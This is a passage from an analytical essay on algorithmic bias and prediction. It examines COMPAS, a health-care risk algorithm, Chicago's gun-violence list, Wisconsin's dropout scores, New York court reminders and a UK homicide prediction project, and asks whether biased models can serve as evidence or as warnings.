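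They cite ample evidence that minorities face a higher risk of arrest for drug and traffic offences, where officers have more choice about whom to stop. COMPAS's general score predicts almost any new offence, from a misdemeanour to a felony, so it mixes crimes for which arrests probably overstate Black offending with crimes for which arrests may understate it.

It is also unclear which records shaped the score. Northpointe's guide describes a sample of more than 30,000 assessments from prisons, jails, parole and probation offices across the country, but the company used it to rank people against other offenders. A score of 4, for instance, means that about 60 per cent of the comparison group looks riskier. Researchers at the company built a separate scale for pretrial release using data on 2,831 felony defendants in Kent County, Michigan, according to a factsheet from Stanford Law School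 (2019). None of the 137 questions in COMPAS is about race, but some are about whether a parent was ever in jail and how many friends use illegal drugs. Northpointe has not published how it weighs the answers.

A model may also make a disparity look larger or smaller than it is. Cofone and Khern-am-Nuai (2026), in *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice*, estimate that Black defendants receive scores 12 to 19 per cent higher than otherwise similar people, and they argue that common statistical models amplify the bias in such data. They treat ProPublica's records as COMPAS's training data, but those records describe people whom COMPAS had already scored, so nobody can tell from them how COMPAS changed the disparity in its actual training data. If models often amplify bias, anyone who used one to measure past discrimination would tend to overestimate it.

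*Measuring Racial Discrimination in Bail Decisions* (Arnold, Dobbie and Hull, 2021) measures discrimination by the courts more directly. In New York City, judges release white defendants before trial more often than Black defendants. That gap could reflect a difference in risk, and nobody can observe how a detained defendant would have behaved if released. But the city assigns cases to judges almost at random, so strict and lenient judges see similar defendants. The economists used the differences between judges to estimate the average risk in each racial group. They concluded that about two thirds of the gap came from judges treating white and Black defendants of the same risk differently. Chun is right to look for evidence of bias in the penal system, but this method provides much better evidence than COMPAS does.

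### The health-care algorithm

Chun's reading works best for a program that US health systems use to choose patients with complex needs for extra care. By industry estimates, such programs score about 200 million people a year. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, found that the program predicted the cost of each patient's care and used it as a proxy for need. At the same score, Black patients were considerably sicker than white patients.

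Scientific American's *Racial Bias Found in a Major Health Care Risk Algorithm* reports that the study covered 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients. Among those the program classified as very high-risk, Black patients had 26.3 per cent more chronic illnesses than white patients. Black patients had less access to care, so health systems spent less on them than on equally sick white patients. Even when spending was equal, more of the money for Black patients went on emergency visits for complications of conditions such as diabetes.

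The program predicted costs equally well for both groups, so a developer who checked only its accuracy would have found nothing wrong. This supports Chun's argument about validation, but it also shows that her proposal requires information beyond the scores. The researchers could use the scores as evidence of unequal care because they had a separate record of how ill the patients were. They note that without access to a program's training data, objective and method, "we can only guess" how it produces a disparity. Outsiders had to guess about Amazon's tool and, to a large extent, about COMPAS.

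Obermeyer and colleagues also simulated a fairer way of choosing patients. According to NIHCM's *Research Insights*, they replaced healthier white patients above the program's cut-off with sicker Black patients from below it, until the Black and white patients at the margin were equally healthy. The share of Black patients among those selected for extra help rose from 17.7 to 46.5 per cent.

They then tried programs that predicted something other than total cost. According to *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink*, switching to a more direct measure of medical need made the predictions fairer and more accurate. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* describes a later method that could identify the less biased target from a sample of only 1,024 patients. The original findings come from one algorithm at one academic medical centre,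 as *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* points out, so the figures may differ elsewhere.

This supports Hayles's view that removing bias from a program is useful alongside broader change. The program determines who receives extra care, so correcting it sends more care to people who have been getting too little. A health system could do this immediately, while the causes of unequal access might take decades to remove. It could also keep a copy of the old program as evidence.

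The same repair is harder in Chun's examples. An employer could train a model on job performance instead of past hiring decisions, but it knows only how the people it hired performed. Courts have no reliable record of who reoffends, only of who gets caught. Cofone and Khern-am-Nuai conclude from this that if arrests are a biased measure of offending, a fairer model that predicts arrests less accurately may not be any worse at predicting crime.

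### Models as legal evidence

Jon Kleinberg, Jens Ludwig, Sendhil Mullainathan and Cass Sunstein made a similar argument about the law in *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms* (2018). They thought that algorithms could make discrimination easier to detect, provided that regulators required firms to be open about them. A manager who turns down a woman may not know why, or may not admit it, but a developer has to choose an outcome to predict and a set of past cases to learn from. If the law makes the firm keep a record of these choices, a court can examine them and run the program again with one detail of an application changed.

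They were mainly concerned with discrimination in how a firm builds and uses its program. Chun wants to use the program as evidence against the people whose decisions it learned from, so a court would need to identify those people. It would be easier to show that Amazon's tool penalised the word "women's" than to show that any Amazon recruiter had done so.

Outsiders also need access to the program. ProPublica could study COMPAS because Florida has strong open-records laws, but it obtained the scores but not the formula. Private employers don't have to answer public-records requests, and critics of hiring software told Dastin that applicants might never find out that an employer had used it.

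The best-known American lawsuit over hiring software, *Mobley v. Workday*, concerns the effects of the software itself. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression, sued Workday in 2023 after applying unsuccessfully for more than 100 jobs with employers that used its screening tools. In July 2024 a federal judge in California ruled that Workday could be liable as the employers' agent. In May 2025 she preliminarily allowed other applicants aged 40 and over to join the age claim. Neither ruling decided whether the tools discriminate. Even if the applicants gain access to the models, a tool that serves many employers would be weak evidence of how any one of them hired in the past.

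The large language models that some employers now use to read résumés are weaker evidence still, because they learn mostly from text that has nothing to do with the employer. Auditors usually test them by changing only the name on a résumé. Kyra Wilson and Aylin Caliskan reported in 2024 that the models they tested favoured names associated with white people in 85 per cent of comparisons. In 2025, Jiafu An and colleagues found that five other models tended to score women higher than equally qualified men but marked down Black men. An employer can learn from such an audit how a model would treat its applicants, but not how its own recruiters have treated past applicants.

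Another problem with Chun's suggestion that people thank Amazon for documenting its discrimination is that firms have a reason to delete their models, or never test them for bias, if they expect others to use the models as evidence against them. The public learned about Amazon's tool only because people who knew the project spoke anonymously to a reporter, more than a year after the company had disbanded the team.

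Record-keeping rules can help preserve this evidence. Since October 2025, California has required employers to keep data from automated decision systems for four years. Lawmakers could also shield firms from liability for bias they find by testing their own models. Firms would then have less reason to destroy the evidence, but rejected applicants might not be able to use it in court.

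## Predictions used as warnings

In the second half of her proposal, Chun asks people to treat a forecast as a warning and act to keep it from coming true. Police in Chicago and schools in Wisconsin acted on such forecasts, and New York City reduced a problem that courts elsewhere use risk scores to predict. None of them set out to test Chun's idea, though she has written about the Chicago case.

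### Chicago's list of likely victims

In 2013 the Chicago Police Department tried to reduce gun violence by drawing up a Strategic Subjects List of people at high risk. Saunders, Hunt and Hollywood (2016) evaluated this first version in *Predictions put into practice*. The Illinois Institute of Technology built the model. It estimated a person's chance of becoming a homicide victim from the number of homicide victims previously arrested with that person and the number previously arrested with one of that person's associates. Police analysts reviewed the scores and sent the district commanders a list of 426 names.

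The commanders got little guidance on how to use the list. Most told their officers to visit the people on it, or to approach them if they saw them. Saunders and colleagues observed 48 presentations at the department's performance meetings, and more than two thirds did not mention the list. The advice senior officers did give included finding ways to detain people on the list for longer. Only one of the 22 district commanders, together with a charity that worked with former offenders, visited people to tell them that their lives were at risk. Fewer than 5 per cent of those on the list lived in that district.

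The department would not choose people for the list at random, so the evaluators compared those on it with people who had similar scores and arrest records but were not listed. Over the next year, people on the list were no less likely to be victims of a shooting or homicide. They were 39 per cent more likely to have contact with the police and almost three times as likely to be arrested for a shooting. The second figure is uncertain because it is based on nine arrests among people on the list and five in the matched group. Homicides in the city fell by about four a month after the list appeared, but the evaluators found similar drops when they repeated the analysis as if the list had started several months earlier, so they concluded that it had not caused the fall.

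One possible explanation for the arrests, which police gave the evaluators, is that officers looked for suspects on the list after a shooting, even though it was a forecast of who might die. This may have helped them solve some shootings, but Saunders and colleagues found no sign that it prevented any. Officials also spoke of the list as a means of control. In a 2016 ABC7 Chicago report, police superintendent Eddie Johnson said the department was sending people on the list a message that "their violent behavior will not be tolerated."

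Chun (2018), in *Queering Homophily*, the German version of her essay on network science, cites the increase in arrests as an example of networks producing the reality they are supposed to describe. The evaluation only partly supports this. The model predicted who would be killed, and the list made no measurable difference to who was killed. Arrests for shootings, which the model was not designed to predict, went up. Later versions of the program counted a person's own arrests, so extra arrests could raise that person's next score. Chun also suggests that police visits might increase murders by making people look like informers. Saunders and colleagues found no convincing evidence that the list had increased violence, though they could not rule it out.

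John Hollywood, one of the evaluators, blamed the way the police carried out the program more than the idea of predictive policing, according to Fortune (2016). The pilot cannot show whether he was right, because the police did so little that could count as prevention. But even perfect protection for all 426 people on the list would have saved only three lives, because only three of the 405 people killed in Chicago over the following year were on it.

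The department kept revising the model. Data the city published in 2017 included scores for almost 400,000 people. In January 2020 Chicago's inspector general reported that the police had stopped using the program in November 2019. The inspector general said that the scores were unreliable and that the program risked penalising people for arrests that never led to a conviction.

### Wisconsin's dropout scores

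From 2012 Wisconsin's education department ran the Dropout Early Warning System, which estimated each middle-school student's chance of graduating from high school on time. The people who received these forecasts were supposed to offer help. The model learned from the records of earlier students and used more than 40 facts about each student and school, including test scores, family income and race. It labelled about 11 per cent of students high risk. School counsellors used the labels mainly to decide which new students to look at first when they entered ninth grade, at about 14.

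In *Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools*, Perdomo, Britton and colleagues (2023) checked the predictions against the later records of about 215,000 students. The labels sorted the students well, with nearly 97 per cent of those labelled low-risk graduating on time, compared with 83 per cent of those at moderate risk and fewer than 70 per cent of those at high risk.

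The scores were too pessimistic overall, and more so for white students. Among students whose actual chance of graduating was 80 per cent, the model gave white students about 35 per cent and other students about 60 per cent. A school that offered help in order of score would have reached the white students first. With COMPAS, an exaggerated risk can lead a court to jail a defendant. In Wisconsin it could bring extra help, so using the scores as warnings disadvantaged the students whose risk the model exaggerated least.

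Perdomo and colleagues write that a high-risk label ought to be a "self-negating" prophecy, which is close to Chun's "self-canceling" prediction. To test whether it was, they compared students just on either side of the cut-off between moderate and high risk. These students were almost alike apart from their labels, so a jump in the graduation rate at the cut-off would show the label's effect. Among 1,888 students near the cut-off, the high-risk label raised the chance of graduating by an estimated 5 percentage points. The 95 per cent confidence interval ran from a loss of 2 points to a gain of 12, so the label may have had no effect. The method also provides little evidence about students far below the cut-off, who were most at risk of dropping out.

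How often schools used the system did not explain the weak result, as far as the researchers could test. They suggest that schools may have lacked the guidance and resources to help students labeled high-risk effectively. *On the Actionability of Outcome Prediction* (2023) points out that predicting a student's performance has no effect without an action such as tutoring. Wisconsin recommended that schools attend to high-risk students first, but it did not prescribe how to help them. According to *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025), nobody systematically recorded what help the students got. Without that record, nobody can tell whether schools offered too little help or the wrong kind.

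Perdomo and colleagues then asked whether schools needed individual scores. They trained one model on all the available information and another only on facts about schools and districts, such as class size and local income. With each model, they selected the 11 per cent of students with the highest predicted risk. Of the students selected using all the information, 61 per cent graduated, compared with 68 per cent of those selected using only school and district facts.

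The individual model was better at finding future dropouts, but Perdomo and colleagues argue that the difference would hardly matter in practice. If extra help raises a student's chance of graduating by 5 percentage points, giving it to 11 per cent of the roughly 65,000 students in each Wisconsin grade would produce about 360 more graduates, whichever model chose them. This assumes that the help works equally well for the students each model chooses, which the study did not test. Choosing by school would also miss struggling students in successful districts.

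Predicting by school changes what a government can do in response. Perdomo told The Markup (2023) that it offers "a much more actionable way of improving graduation outcomes". A state can give a school smaller classes or a better building, which it can't do for a single student. Five of Wisconsin's more than 500 high schools account for a tenth of the state's dropouts, and only about 70 per cent of their students graduate. Raising their graduation rate to the state average of 90 per cent would prevent two thirds of their dropouts, or nearly 7 per cent of the state's total. By the same rough arithmetic, the 360 extra graduates would amount to about 5.5 per cent of the state's dropouts.

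No one has shown how to achieve either result. Even so, the school forecast is closer to Chun's idea because it directs attention to the conditions that produce the outcome. Perdomo and colleagues link those conditions to segregation between districts. They warn against applying their findings to places with a very different social geography, such as New York City.

The Wisconsin Department of Public Instruction withdrew the scores in October 2023, telling districts it wanted to explore tools that would meet schools' current needs. As of August 2026 it was still evaluating the system's future, according to its web page *WISEdash for Districts Dropout Early Warning System (DEWS) Dashboards*.

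### Changing the court's procedure

Courts can likewise use predictions to sort people by risk or to reduce the risk. In *Interventions over Predictions*, Barabas, Dinakar and colleagues (2017) argue that the debate over risk scores has concentrated on bias and accuracy and neglected what the scores are for. Early statistical tools relied on facts such as a defendant's criminal record. These could help a judge decide whom not to release but gave little idea how to make release safer, because nobody can change a past record. Later tools added factors that a court programme might change, such as employment and drug use.

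Barabas and colleagues think these later tools still use the wrong statistical methods. Regression and machine learning find factors that correlate with reoffending but may not cause it. If unemployed defendants reoffend more often, unemployment may be a cause, or addiction may cause both the unemployment and the reoffending. A job programme would help in the first case but perhaps not in the second. Barabas and colleagues would therefore use machine learning to find possible causes and then test them with causal methods. They apply the same reasoning to pretrial decisions, citing evidence that high bail, which often keeps defendants in jail, increases later reoffending.

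This provides a way to find out what would prevent the predicted outcome, which Chun's proposal lacks. But many of the causes that Barabas and colleagues have in mind are facts about the defendant, whereas Chun wants institutions to change too. Institutions can reduce missed court dates, for example, yet many courts use risk tools to predict which defendants will fail to appear, as if this depended mainly on the defendant.

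Alissa Fishbane, Aurélie Ouss and Anuj Shah tested another explanation in *Behavioral nudges reduce failure to appear for court* (2020). They studied people in New York City who had received a summons for a minor offence, such as drinking in public. Anyone who missed the hearing faced an arrest warrant. The old summons form made the date and place easy to overlook, so the researchers helped the city redesign it to show these at the top and warn clearly about the warrant. Missed appearances fell by 13 per cent. In a separate experiment, they randomly assigned people who had given a phone number to receive text reminders or none. About 38 per cent of those without reminders missed their hearing, compared with 30 per cent of those with them. The researchers estimated that the two changes led to 30,000 fewer arrest warrants over three years.

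The new form went to everyone and the reminders did not depend on risk, so neither required an individual risk score. The study therefore did not test the use of a model as a warning. It does show that part of what a risk tool would treat as a defendant's unreliability came from the court's own paperwork. A model trained on the old records would have learned from the missed hearings but had no data on the form's design. Almost a third of people who got reminders still missed their hearings, and a study of minor offences cannot show how well reminders would work for people facing serious charges.

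Fishbane and colleagues also found that members of the public were more likely than criminal justice professionals to think people missed court on purpose. This belief made them less supportive of clearer information and more supportive of punishment. A score attached to a defendant could encourage the same belief, although the researchers did not test that.

### Who has to act

New York's courts could change a form cheaply, and they stood to benefit from fewer missed hearings. An organisation that benefits from a predicted outcome has less reason to prevent it. A manager who prefers to hire men could find a forecast of more male recruits reassuring. In Chicago, officers could use the list to make arrests, which police departments commonly count as success, while the extra attention burdened the people on the list.

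Climate change has the same problem, because fossil fuel companies profit from emissions while other people suffer much of the damage. Chun's 2015 essay began with how little governments had done after decades of warnings, so the climate comparison gives no reason to expect a warning to be enough. But climate projections are public, and voters, courts and other governments can use them to demand action. An employer's forecast of its own hiring usually stays inside the company, so the people it disadvantages cannot see it.

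In The New Inquiry interview, Chun said that "we" respond to a climate forecast by fixing the real-world problem, which leaves open who should act in a particular case. Sometimes the people with the duty to act lack the power. Wisconsin's counsellors could arrange tutoring but could not change how much money a district had. A biased employer has the power to change its hiring, and US law forbids it to discriminate, but someone else may have to enforce the law. In April 2025 President Donald Trump ordered federal agencies to give low priority to cases based on a practice's unequal effects rather than on proof of intent. Applicants using a forecast of such effects would then depend more on private lawsuits or state regulators.

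Another response is to predict the behavior of people in power. In *Studying Up* (2020), Chelsea Barabas and other researchers described a model that estimated how likely a judge was to set bail that a defendant could not afford. They built it to provoke discussion and did not want courts to adopt it. It fits Chun's reasoning more closely than the Chicago list did, because it predicts the behavior of the person whose decision would have to change.

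A British project raises the question of who would act on a forecast, and how. In January 2023 the Ministry of Justice began the Homicide Prediction Project with the Home Office and two police forces, to find out whether official data could help assess who might kill. The campaign group Statewatch obtained documents about the project under freedom of information law and published them in *UK Ministry of Justice secretly developing murder prediction system*. One force, Greater Manchester Police, shared data on between 100,000 and 500,000 people. The ministry expected "health markers", which covered mental health, addiction and disability, to be strong predictors.

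Statewatch says the data included victims and witnesses as well as suspects. The ministry said it had used existing data on convicted offenders to study the risk that people on probation would commit serious violence. It described the project as "for research purposes only" and promised a report "in due course", according to Screenshot's *UK government’s new murder prediction tool draws comparison to Tom Cruise film*. But the ministry's documents refer to "future operationalisation", so it had at least considered using the work in practice. By April 2025 it had renamed the project "sharing data to improve risk assessment", according to a Guardian report reproduced in Statewatch's *Media coverage*.

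If addiction did turn out to predict killing, the government could take that as a warning about missing care and pay for more treatment. The police could also use the same prediction to watch people with addictions more closely, which would repeat Chicago's approach. Statewatch wants the ministry to stop the project and the government to invest in welfare services.

Hong (2022) makes a broader objection similar to Statewatch's demand in *Predictions Without Futures*, arguing that the growing faith in prediction makes it possible to think about social problems "only as objects of calculative control". Prediction never delivers full control, but people continue to expect it after each failure. Chicago fits this description, since the police spent years on new versions of a model whose first version had not measurably reduced violence. The objection also applies to Chun's proposal, because even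 a person who rejects a predicted future starts from the outcome that a developer chose to predict.

Wisconsin is a partial counterexample. For a decade the state's system gave each child a probability of dropping out, which is the kind of narrowing Hong describes. But Perdomo and colleagues used another predictive model to argue for helping whole schools. Prediction can broaden choices when researchers change what they predict and whom they expect to respond.

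Before they build a model, the people who commission it can also ask what they would do with its results. According to *Preventative analytics for youth justice* (2026), by Britain's Ministry of Justice, some members of an advisory panel warned that even if a model for preventing youth crime could identify concerns about a child, services might not have the capacity to act on them. They told the ministry to make sure the right resources were in place.
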